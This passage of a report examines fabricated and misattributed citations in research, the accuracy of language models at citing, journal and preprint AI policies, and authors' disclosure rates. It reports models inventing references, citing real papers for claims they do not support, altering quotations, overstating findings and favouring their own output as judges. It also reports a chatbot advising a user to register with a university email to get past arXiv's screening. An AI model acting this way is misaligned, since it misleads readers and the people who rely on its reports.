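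Replacing invented references can also hide how a paper was written. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) reports that Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, discovered that 12 of the 14 references in a paper on mental health after bowel surgery did not exist. The author, Marie Atallah, said that the list had gone in by mistake, an oversight affected by a brain injury. She supplied two replacement lists, the first with more non-existent works and the second with real ones. References found only after publication may support a paper's claims, but the claims were not based on them.

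A public correction suited the dental paper because the garbled reference was based on a real preprint. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's head of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that the company corrects a paper if the authors can document what went wrong, for example with a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. He said such references more often indicate wider problems with the content.

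An expression of concern is a notice that warns readers about possible problems with a work, usually while the publisher investigates. It is the quickest formal remedy because the publisher does not have to reach a verdict first. In 2026, Springer Nature decided to start issuing these notices for books (Retraction Watch, *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books*, 2026). Michał Wójcik, a research integrity specialist who had found several books with non-existent references, called this "a pretty bold move" but wondered whether corrections or retractions would follow.

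Retraction tells readers not to rely on the work at all, but it can be slow. *Disability Studies Quarterly* investigated and retracted its article, whose author admitted using AI, in the same month, but the education editorial stood for about six months. Vainker, a critic of the British Educational Research Association (BERA), writes in *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement* that it took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references. The number of people who must agree may cause some of the delay. Taylor & Francis states that its integrity team makes final decisions in agreement with the journal's editorial team, which is awkward if the editors wrote the article. Publishers can also retract in bulk. Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university's retractions rise drastically* (2025) reports that *Neurosurgical Review* had retracted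 129 papers by 10 February 2025, after a flood of AI-generated letters and commentaries.

### Should one fabricated citation sink a paper?

Cabanac thinks a paper with fabricated citations does not belong in the literature, and compares it to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that inventing citations undermines the way science tests and extends its knowledge, because citations let readers check claims. A fabricated citation may also show that nobody checked the rest of the paper.

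Others want to punish the authors as well. In July 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article with fake references after a paper in *Bioethics* exposed them. In response, Leiter (2026), in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, proposed that journals jointly impose a five-year ban on anyone caught submitting such citations. Such a ban might deter careless authors, but journals would need a fair way to tell an invented reference from one that software had garbled.

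The usual argument against automatic retraction is that the findings may be unaffected. If researchers measured something themselves and cited a non-existent paper in the introduction, the citation doesn't affect their measurements. Automatic retraction would also be drastic, since it would remove more than 2,500 of the papers in the *Lancet* audit over only one or two fabricated citations each. Even Cabanac asks publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly and then assess whether to correct or retract.

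Naddaf and Quill report that the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would treat fabricated citations as research misconduct if they serve as data that directly support the findings, as they can in literature reviews and bibliometric studies. In a review, the cited papers are the evidence, so inventing one is like inventing a patient in a trial. Hosseini adds that the journal must publish a correction even if the findings are unaffected. By this standard, the dental paper needed only a correction if Duane was right about its conclusions. The education editorial, however, had no measurements to support its case, which rested largely on what other scholars had written.

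The reply's weak point is that it often relies on the authors' own assurance. Duane said that he and his co-authors had verified every reference, yet one was corrupt. An editor therefore has good reason to ask for more than a statement that the conclusions stand. The authors should be able to name the source they read for the claim, and someone else should check that it supports the claim. If they cannot name one, they must remove the claim, and if the main argument depends on it, the paper should be retracted.

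## Do newer models still invent sources, and do their real sources support their claims?

The best current models seldom invent references, but they still cite real sources for claims those sources do not support. Someone has to read the source to detect this, so there is less evidence about it than about invented references, and the studies are harder to compare.

### From 55% to almost none

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18% from GPT-4, which was then new. Among the citations to real works, 43% of those from GPT-3.5 and 24% of those from GPT-4 had substantive errors.

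Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to current models. This was part of a larger project at Stanford University, in which they retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the model's release date. They then compared the value of the line on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

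e = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported, and an e of 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou class a finding as expired if e is 0.2 or less. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had become stronger. Most of the expired findings concerned tasks that models used to do badly, such as counting letters, doing arithmetic in unusual number bases and citing real works. One of the three findings that became stronger is that models favour their own output when acting as judges.

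A finding can count as "expired" while models still fabricate many citations. If the effect is simply the share of citations that are fabricated, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 11%, which is still a lot. It can also expire while the effect stays strong in some of the 20 models. The results for individual models are more informative. Two recent ones, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely fabricated citations, though some others still did. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the leading models have fabrication rates at or near zero. Models also still invent the names of software packages and make things up about niche subjects. These faults have declined, but less than fabricated citations have.

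Some other recent studies found much higher rates. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 beat the average score of senior trainees on a postgraduate orthopaedics examination, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, in correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a preprint by Shi and colleagues, compared six AI systems that write medical research papers. A review of it on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, gives fabrication rates of 2.9% to 36.8% for citations. The best system improved when the researchers added a step that checked and repaired its citations, so the rate depends on both the model and the software around it.

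Studies like these often describe models that are already old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) looked at 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested a model that was at least a year old. In 2024, the median age was 226 days for preprints and 504 for journal articles. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 article in *PLOS One* that drew conclusions about generative AI in general but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The rate of fabricated citations reported in a journal article therefore usually applies to an earlier generation of models, and readers need to know which model was tested to interpret it.

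### Why published papers lag behind the best models

The audits found that fabricated citations were still rising in late 2025 and early 2026. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's results, because not all authors use the best models and their papers take time to appear.

Many researchers use a free chatbot or whatever their university pays for, which may be a smaller or older model than the ones that did well at Stanford. The chatbot may also answer without searching, which Niimi found makes errors likely for all but the most cited papers. The same researcher can get sound references one day and invented ones the next, depending on whether the chatbot searched.

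Fabricated citations can also appear in print long after the release of the model that produced them, especially in books. For example, a doctoral student might draft a review in the autumn of 2025 with a model from 2024, submit it in January, revise it in the spring and see it published in August 2026. An audit would count any fabricated citation in it as a case from August 2026, two years after the model's release.

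Old text also survives in new papers. Researchers reuse paragraphs from grant applications and theses, and they keep references in software for years. If a chatbot invented a reference in 2024 and the researcher saved it, a better model in 2026 won't remove it unless somebody asks the model to check. Authors may not know the reference is there. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told Fortune (2026) that he began the investigation after an AI tool silently inserted a fabricated source into his own work. This embarrassed him even though he develops AI for healthcare and knew about the problem.

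Growing use of models can offset a lower fabrication rate. If authors take 1,000 references from models that fabricate 5% of them, they get 50 fabricated citations, the same number they would get from 10,000 references at a rate of 0.5%.

If old models and slow publication explain most of the recent cases, the rate should start to fall in 2027 in published papers, and earlier in preprints. If it keeps rising, either authors are still using poor tools or the newest models do worse in everyday work than in tests.

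### How a real source can fail a claim

Take the trial of Drug X again, and suppose that it found a one-third fall in relapse over six months among adults with mild disease. A text can misuse this trial in several ways:

- **Wrong source.** The text states the result correctly but cites a paper about the drug's side effects.
- **Overstated finding.** The text cites the trial for the claim that Drug X halves relapse, or calls a modest result a breakthrough.
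- **Dropped qualification.** The text says that Drug X cuts relapse by a third and leaves out the six months, the adults and the mild disease.
- **No source.** The text makes the claim without citing anything, or puts a reference at the end of a paragraph where it supports only the last sentence.

The first three are unsupported claims. A dropped qualification is the hardest to notice because every word of the sentence may appear in the paper. A missing source is easier to notice, but checking the reference list will never reveal it.

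### Real references, wrong papers

In the largest recent test of frontier models, Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references had problems, as did 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. The rates did not differ significantly between topics with many publications and topics with few.

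Only 0.6% of these errors were fabrications, or fewer than two in every thousand references. In 77% of the errors, the reference gave a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Comparing a reference with PubMed shows whether the number fits the title and authors, but not whether the article supports the sentence. Yesil Science therefore goes further than the check when it describes the mismatched references as real papers cited for claims they never made. In some cases, searching for the title instead of the number might lead to the right article, which might say exactly what the review claimed. In others, the number may lead to the only real article involved. A reference that matches its PubMed record could also fail to support the claim, so the share of unsupported claims may be higher or lower than these rates.

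These errors are at least easy to catch automatically. Shin and colleagues had a language model check references by working through a series of verification questions. Of 270 references that experts had judged, 62 had problems, and the model caught 60 of them, including every fabrication and every wrong PubMed number. It wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound ones. It did far better than the free tools that Badalova and Mayr tested, though on different references and types of error.

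*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a smaller test that went beyond reference lists. Researchers asked Claude, Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Codex to review a field for which they had a benchmark of 102 articles. Every article named in the five scored searches and the finished reviews was real, although one search excluded from the scoring reported a non-existent article with an unrelated paper's DOI. But NotebookLM altered seven quotations, two search reports gave real articles the wrong titles, and one quotation attributed to an article came from a referee's comment on it. Altered quotations are particularly bad errors because readers expect words in quotation marks to be exact. Claude cited 79 articles, against 41 for NotebookLM and 27 for Codex, and covered all 18 that the researchers considered substantial. One of the two people who ranked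 the reviews put Claude's first but noted that its length gave it "more opportunities to get it wrong".

### Claims that go further than the evidence

*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* comes closer to testing whether real sources support the models' claims. The researchers had a GPT model and a Gemini model draft updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. They checked the drafts by hand and counted 62 errors in GPT's and 36 in Gemini's. GPT took the wrong data from a study 15 times and invented 12 studies. Gemini reported 20 of 23 numerical trial results correctly, compared with 16 of 26 for GPT, but it was especially prone to overstatement. It presented early results as grounds for changing standard treatment, and both models called modest effects "practice-changing".

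Models also overstate findings when they only have to summarise one paper, without finding references. In July 2025, Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported on a study that compared 4,900 summaries by ten versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek with the original papers, which included 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. The researchers checked whether each summary's claims about the results were broader than the paper's own. Typically, a paper would report that a treatment *was* effective in the patients studied, and the summary would say that it *is* effective. The researchers also had summaries of some of the papers by medical experts, and the models were about five times as likely as the experts to generalise too broadly. Asking the models to be accurate made them overgeneralise more, and newer versions tended to do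 worse than older ones.

That last result is a reason not to assume that every fault becomes less common in newer models, as fabrication has. But these models date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may have reversed since. Commentators quoted by Live Science also wanted tests on other scientific tasks and on non-English texts.

### A real paper that says the opposite

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether a medical paper supports a claim. In one example from their training data, a language model wrote the claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplants more than another drug, epsilon-aminocaproic acid. Search software matched the claim with a real paper, "Aminocaproic Acid (amicar) as an alternative to aprotinin (trasylol) in liver transplantation", which contradicts it. According to the abstract, the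 patients who received aminocaproic acid lost the least blood during surgery and needed the fewest plasma transfusions.

Suppose an author makes the claim and cites this paper for it. A checking program that looks up the PubMed number, 24935303, will find an article whose title, authors, journal and year all match the reference. The *Lancet* team's software and Zhao's title search would both pass it. So would any tool Badalova and Mayr tested that has a database covering medicine, because those tools only compare a reference's details with database records. A peer reviewer who skims the reference list would probably accept it too, since the title names both drugs and the operation. None of these checks compares the claim with the paper's content, although anyone who read the abstract would find the error in under a minute.

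The claim may still have some support, because the model based it on a different article that was meant to support it. An author who looked into the matter would therefore have to cite both articles and explain why they disagree. Replacing the reference with one that agrees with the claim would correct the citation but mislead the reader.

### How hard it is to judge support

Jin and colleagues used their model to check answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5. They asked for citations in seven formats, split the answers into claims, and compared each claim with the article cited for it. The requested format strongly affected how many claims were unsupported. GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o, but a similar share were unsupported, so its answers would contain more unsupported claims in total. GPT-5 is no longer new, and the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

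Rates like these depend on the judge. Three people with biomedical training each rated 100 pairs of claims and abstracts on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement. Their individual ratings matched the verdict they later agreed on in only 54, 57 and 69 cases. With three options (contradicts, neutral, supports), about a quarter of their ratings still differed from the agreed verdict. Large models such as GPT-5 matched the human labels on about 72% to 74% of a set of 14,274 pairs, and the small model did about as well.

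Many of the disagreements are reasonable. One claim in that set is that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source discusses only two of them. The human label was neutral, and the model's was partial agreement. A study that counts partial support as a failure will report a higher failure rate than one that accepts it. The rate also depends on how much of each source the raters read. These raters read only titles and abstracts, so they could not have credited a claim whose support was only in the full text. Differences of a few percentage points between studies of this kind therefore mean very little.

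### How often people get citations wrong

Systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to the *Lancet* letter as quoted by CIDRAP. Compared with that rate, GPT-5.5 did better in the cardiology test than human authors usually do, and Claude and Gemini did slightly worse.

I would not put much weight on this comparison, however.

The one-in-four figure counts a misprinted page number the same as a reference to the wrong paper, whereas most of the models' errors were references to the wrong paper.

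People also cite papers that do not support their claims on matters where mistakes can do harm. Jin and colleagues ran their model on recent clinical practice guidelines, which advise doctors on treatment, and checked 100 of the flagged citations by hand. A substantial share were misattributions, many of them about the effects of treatments. We can't tell from this how common such errors are in guidelines, because the model had already picked out the suspicious citations. But some errors did get past expert committees and several rounds of review.

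The comparison of summaries is fairer because the same researchers judged the models and the experts on the same kind of task. The models did clearly worse. But journalists overstate findings too, even in stories about this subject. In 2025 researchers at Deakin University checked 176 citations that ChatGPT had produced for reviews on mental health. They found that 19.9% were fabricated and that 45.4% of the real ones had errors such as a wrong date or DOI. Tech.co reported the study under the headline "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time". It could reach that figure only by counting real papers with faulty details as fabrications.

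## What do journals require of AI-generated text, and do authors comply?

Most journals let researchers write with the help of a language model if they disclose it and check the result. Far more authors use a model than disclose it. It is harder to say how many break a rule by not disclosing, because journals disagree about which uses an author has to disclose.

### The medical editors' rules

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under that section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, people are responsible for the accuracy of anything they write with AI's help, because AI can produce text that sounds authoritative but is incorrect, incomplete or biased.

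ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that journals should ask authors at submission whether they used AI. Authors who did should explain how in both the cover letter and the paper. Nobody should list a chatbot as an author. Failure to disclose may count as misconduct "in some circumstances", which leaves individual editors considerable discretion.

ICMJE also states, "Referencing AI-generated material as the primary source is not acceptable." Under this rule, an author who makes a claim about Drug X has to cite the trial itself, not a chatbot's answer. ICMJE in effect adds to Hardwig's account that a chain of references may not end with a chatbot, so it refuses to treat model output as testimony.

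The same recommendations let an author put the chatbot's sentence into the paper, as long as a person has reviewed and edited it. The sentence is acceptable as the author's own but not as a quotation from ChatGPT, because an author who presents it as their own takes responsibility for it.

The ICMJE rule has no exception for studies of how chatbots answer medical questions, in which the chatbots' replies are the data and researchers have to refer to them. ICMJE almost certainly does not mean to forbid such studies, which medical journals publish regularly, but the wording leaves this unclear.

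### Where publishers disagree

Journal policies nearly all agree on authorship. *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), a tally by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, covers 49 policies, of which 45 rule out AI authors and four do not address the matter. Forty-four of the policies require disclosure, but publishers mean different things by it.

Journals differ on whether authors must declare AI copy-editing. The *Science* journals do not ask authors to declare AI help with the clarity of their language, according to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation from declaration, but not substantive changes to sentence structure. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, exempted "AI assisted copy editing" in an earlier version of its advice, *AI guidance for our researchers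 and communities*, but its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* requires authors to declare it. An author who uses a chatbot to copy-edit a paragraph therefore has nothing to declare at *Science*, but must add a statement if *Science* rejects the paper and they submit it to *Nature*.

*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing language is green (permitted), extensive copy-editing is amber (permitted with human checking and disclosure), and fabricating citations is red (forbidden). The policy is not entirely clear about whether authors must disclose green uses. It states only that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", which sounds optional.

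Publishers differ more over text that a model has drafted. *Science* banned it in January 2023 but lifted the ban later that year, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported. It now accepts such text if the authors declare it in the acknowledgements. Elsevier objects to sections generated "without genuine intellectual contribution from the author", a test that an editor could hardly apply from the manuscript alone. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, revised its rules in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that authors may use AI to prepare research papers but no longer to draft opinion pieces or letters to the editor. Editors had received a surge of these, often from people with no expertise in the subject. (The RheumNow article carries its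 own disclosure: its author used AI to research and organise it.)

In the humanities, Cambridge University Press sets rules similar to those of the science publishers in *Preparing your materials*. It bars AI authors, asks for a declaration and applies the usual plagiarism policy. *Disability Studies Quarterly* is much stricter and bans nearly all AI-generated content.

Computing conferences have moved in opposite directions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society in the field, used to require full disclosure of generated text (ACM, 2023), but it dropped the requirement for writing in May 2026. Authors must still describe in the methods section any AI use that bears on their conclusions, such as generating data or code. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes the new policy, which holds all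 named authors accountable for problematic content "regardless of the source". But ACM FAccT (2026), one of ACM's own conferences, bans generated text altogether and requires a statement about AI even from authors who used none.

The differences between these policies matter most for references, given how many fabricated citations the audits found. *Science* does not require authors to declare that AI helped them gather references. Elsevier allows authors to use AI for this but asks them to declare it, and warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection. The JAMA Network forbids authors to use AI to generate or format references. The ban on formatting makes sense because a model can corrupt a genuine reference while copying it, and ordinary reference managers do the job without that risk.

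The table sets out the main rules. A dash marks a point that the sources named above do not cover.

| Policy | AI as author | Text drafted by a model | What to disclose, and where | Citing model output | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No | Allowed after human review | How authors used AI; cover letter and paper | Not as a primary source | Correction; possible misconduct |
| Springer Nature | No | Allowed with checking, but not whole manuscripts | All use, including copy-editing; declaration at end, methods for research | — | Editors intervene or refer to publisher |
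| *Science* | No | Allowed | Drafting and translation, but not polishing; acknowledgements | Not if an AI tool is an author | Editors may decline the paper |
| JAMA Network | No | Allowed, except in opinion pieces and letters | Software, version, maker, dates and use, but not grammar checks; acknowledgements | — | — |
| Elsevier | No | Allowed if the author contributes intellectually | Tool, purpose and oversight, but not basic grammar checks; before references | AI not citable as an author | Possible rejection for fabricated references |
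| Cambridge University Press | No | Allowed within plagiarism rules | AI use | — | — |
| ACM | No | Allowed | Use in the research only; methods | — | Rejection or retraction |
| ACM FAccT | No | Banned | Any use, or none; statement at end | — | Rejection without review |

In 2023 the *Science* journals wrote that AI tools must not have authored cited sources "in whole or in part". If "authored" means "written", this rule would now exclude a large share of the recent literature, because models helped to write it. The rule makes sense only if "authored" means being listed as an author.

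### Why a model may not be an author

Publishers bar AI tools from authorship because the tools cannot take responsibility for a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, gives this reason and adds that AI tools, which are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. Elsevier also requires that an author be able to approve the final version and ensure that any questions about its accuracy are resolved. Under COPE's statement, as quoted in Oklahoma State University Library's *Publisher Policies*, human authors are fully responsible for their papers, "even those parts produced by an AI tool".

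The main objection to banning AI models as authors on grounds of accountability is that journals already list authors who cannot answer for the work. ACM's 2023 policy let researchers who died before publication appear as co-authors, with the permission of their estate or next of kin, and stated that not all authors would necessarily be equally accountable. Few of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example could have defended their whole article. If a paper may have a dead co-author because the living ones can answer for it, the same reasoning would seem to allow a model as co-author alongside a responsible human. The argument from accountability shows that every paper needs at least one author who can answer for it, but the ban depends on the stronger claim that every author must be able to.

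A defender of the ban can reply that the dead researcher, unlike a model, was answerable while doing the work and had agreed to be. A practical reason for the ban is that co-authors could blame a model that shared the byline for whatever went wrong. ACM FAccT rules out that excuse by stating that authors cannot transfer responsibility to a model or share it with one. This seems to me the better argument, though it is about keeping people honest and would apply just as well to a model that never made a mistake.

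The ban on listing models as authors leaves a gap in the rule against ghost authorship, which forbids leaving out someone who did enough to count as an author. Since a model can never count as one, a paper it wrote almost entirely has no ghost author under the rules, although readers are misled in much the same way about who did the thinking. Readers could learn this from a disclosure, but ACM no longer asks for disclosure of AI use in writing.

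### How many authors disclose

*How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (Awesome Capital, 2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, summarizes two *JAMA* research letters that counted disclosures of AI use in submitted manuscripts. Roy Perlis and colleagues found that authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025. The rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over that period. Sara Schroter and colleagues found a rate of 5.7% among more than 25,000 submissions to BMJ journals between April and November 2024.

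Both publishers required authors to answer a question about AI when they submitted, so forgetfulness cannot explain disclosure rates this low. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, an earlier analysis of the same journals by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that the JAMA Network's question covered editing as well as writing. In the *JAMA* letter, about two-thirds of the disclosures were for correcting or refining language and only 5.5% were for drafting. In the BMJ sample, 31% of those who disclosed AI use did not name the tool.

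Published papers contain even fewer disclosures. In *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), He and Bu found that about 70% of the journals they analysed had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1% of the full papers they examined from 2023 onwards explicitly disclosed AI use.

Computer scientists disclose far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers at EMNLP. ICLR requires disclosure and rejects papers without review if their authors used a model extensively and did not disclose it. This policy may account for some of the difference, though researchers who build language models may also be less embarrassed to admit using them.

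### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Nobody can observe directly how many papers a model helped to write, but models favour certain words. In Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, the estimate comes from 379 such words, ranging from "delves" to "these", in about 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central. For any one word,

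β = (q − h) / (m − h)

where β is the share of papers written with some help from a model, q is the share of all papers that contain the word, h is the share that would contain it if models did not exist, and m is the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it. The researchers can count q. They estimate h by extending the word's trend from 2018 to 2022. They do not know m, but it cannot be more than 1, and putting 1 in its place gives the lowest value that β could have.

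In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%. Models therefore helped with at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, of abstracts. The true share must be higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts do not contain "these". To get a closer estimate, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a group. If the group is large enough, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one of its words, and the minimum comes close to the true share. If the group is too large, nearly every human-written paper does too, and the estimate becomes unstable, so they chose a medium-sized group. In simulations where the true share was known, the method was never off by more than two percentage points.

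The researchers estimate that a model helped with 77% of the papers from 2025 and 89% of those from December, including papers in which a model only polished a paragraph. To compare sections fairly, they took passages of 255 words and found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. Models therefore do more of the writing where authors interpret their results, which is where the tendency to overgeneralise can do the most damage. The estimates for 2025 ranged from 28% for papers from the UK to 85% for those from South Korea, which suggests that many authors use models to write in a foreign language.

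These estimates depend on h, which nobody has been able to measure since ChatGPT appeared. People may have picked up words from chatbots, which would make the estimates too high, and they may also avoid words that have become notorious, which would make the estimates too low. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, address this uncertainty more openly than most. They counted marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers, allowed for each paper's length, and used 392 papers with disclosed AI use to learn what assisted writing looks like. They then tried three assumptions about how common the words would be today without models. Their main estimate for 2025 is 54%, but another assumption gives about 80%, and their other checks give estimates as low as 36%.

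Another method takes samples of human and AI-generated sentences and finds the mixture of the two that best fits a paper's words. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) uses this method and cites tests with errors below 3.5%. But the result depends on which model and prompts produced the AI sample. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this general kind estimated AI use in the same set of computer science abstracts at 18% and 35%.

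### Why an estimate cannot convict an author

Word frequencies can show that models helped write most of the papers in a large collection, but not which papers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts from December 2025 had AI help. If that is right, the word "these" appears in about 58% of the assisted abstracts and 33% of the rest. Finding it in a particular abstract raises the probability that a model was involved from 68% to 79%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 57%. These changes are too small to justify accusing an author. A rarer word such as "delves" is stronger evidence, but some people used it before 2022, and authors can delete it. Saad and Ting found that the excess of marker words in assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

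Detection software classifies individual texts. Holzwarth and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly found it inaccurate, but the studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024, and detectors have since improved. The position paper track at NeurIPS, a large conference, publishes arguments about machine learning. Its chairs (2026) required authors to write the papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. They ran all the submissions through a detector called Pangram, which splits a text into passages and flags each one that looks AI-generated. Based on the results, they rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without review. For another 123, they told the authors to prove that they had followed the rule.

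Before using the detector, the chairs tested it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT, and it flagged fewer than half the passages in each. They also had a model edit passages from ten human-written papers in various ways, and the detector flagged none of the edits that the rules allowed. The first test is reassuring about authors who used no AI, but the second is too small to show much about authors who used it lightly. A detector that wrongly flagged one lightly edited passage in five would still have about a one-in-nine chance of flagging none in a test of ten. The chairs did set high thresholds, usually 80% or 90% of a paper's passages, but these may not protect authors who used AI lightly, because an author who has a model polish one passage probably has it polish the rest.

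The detector's results also depend heavily on passage length. With passages of 250 to 350 words, 43% of submissions had at least 90% of their text flagged. With passages of about 100 words, which the chairs used for their decisions, this fell to 13%. Authors who could appeal had to supply a version history showing that the substance of the paper existed before the AI edits. A version history is much better evidence than a detector's score, but honest authors who had not kept their drafts could not provide one.

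The chairs accepted that a careful author could have a model rephrase a paper and then verify every line. They objected that readers cannot tell whether an author has done this, so reviewers have to do the checking. That is a reason to restrict generated text even if much of it is accurate.

### Why authors do not disclose

It seems certain that authors underreport their use of AI. Even the 28% estimated for the UK, the lowest of the 20 countries with the most papers, is nearly five times the JAMA Network's disclosure rate in late 2025. Saad and Ting compared use and disclosure within one set of papers and found one disclosure for every 66 papers with traces of AI. Perlis told MedPage Today that AI use is "absolutely underreported" and that journals "simply have to trust authors to be honest". But comparing the 3.3% who disclosed at the JAMA Network with the 89% in PubMed Central would greatly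 exaggerate the number of rule-breakers. The 3.3% covers a period going back to 2023, the 89% covers a single month, and the two groups of authors differ. The 89% also includes light editing that some journals exempt.

Schroter and colleagues suggest that authors either leave out their AI use deliberately or do not know what they have to disclose. Confusion about the rules is plausible, since Springer Nature and ACM both recently reversed theirs, in opposite directions. Some authors may also stay silent because, as RheumNow reports, they fear editors will hold a disclosure against them. At the JAMA Network, manuscripts that editors rejected, or that authors withdrew before review, were more likely to contain a disclosure than those that did well. This does not show that editors penalised disclosure, since weaker papers may rely on AI more. Even so, authors gain little by disclosing, and it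 may hurt their chances of publication.

NeurIPS, by contrast, gave authors an incentive to disclose AI use. The chairs applied a lower rejection threshold to papers whose authors had denied using AI or had not declared it, and rejected 22 of them for having half or more of their passages flagged.

More disclosure would not necessarily tell readers much. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found an identical statement in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions, declaring that the authors had developed all the ideas themselves and took full responsibility. Publishers encourage such stock statements. Elsevier supplies a sentence with blanks for the tool and the reason, in which the authors confirm that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed". Authors can sign it whether they checked every reference or none. A statement of what they checked would be more useful, and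 62% of respondents in the same study expected a disclosure to describe human oversight.

*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) argues that the problem is unaccountable papers rather than AI-written ones, and that ACM was therefore right to stop asking who wrote the sentences. The weakness of this argument is that an author's accountability does little for readers until someone finds a mistake, whereas a disclosure might have told them where to look.

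Journals can enforce rules about errors more easily than rules about disclosure, because they don't need to know how an error arose. The organisers of ACL 2026 had people check every suspect reference in the accepted papers, then rejected more than 100 papers that contained invented references, whether a model or a person had invented them. The organisers later confirmed that these papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

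## What do preprint servers accept, and what do they penalise?

Preprint servers post papers without peer review, so they have fewer chances than journals to catch a careless author. arXiv, the largest of them, lets authors write with language models, but since May 2026 it has threatened a one-year ban for anyone who submits model output without checking it.

arXiv's standing policy treats generative AI much like research equipment. Authors must report any significant use of it, as they would report an instrument or a piece of software, in line with the customs of their field. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, including any invented references or plagiarised passages that a model contributed. No one may list an AI tool as an author. The policy doesn't define "significant", so two physicists who both had a chatbot rewrite their introductions could reasonably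 disagree about whether to mention it.

### Why a quick look stopped working

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with expertise in their subjects. They check that a submission suits the site and looks like serious research, but they don't referee it. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, described this to Singh (2025) as "career review". A moderator who knew the field could usually tell at a glance whether the author knew it too. An author who announced that Einstein was wrong and ignored everything physicists had written on the matter would not get through.

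Ginsparg said that language models had made this quick look unreliable. The abstract and even single paragraphs of a generated paper can seem reasonable, and the gaps appear only when someone tries to follow the argument. He suspected that reviewers had always taken good prose as a sign of good work, and that with language models it could now be a sign of poor work. When his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, it produced a complete paper with figures and references in under five minutes, along with instructions for submitting it to arXiv. It also advised registering with a university email address, which arXiv accepted as a credential at the time.

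arXiv's rejection rate has climbed since 2023. Ginsparg attributed the surge mainly to new submitters. Some are sincere people whom a chatbot has encouraged too much, and others want to pad their CVs.

### New hurdles for reviews and newcomers

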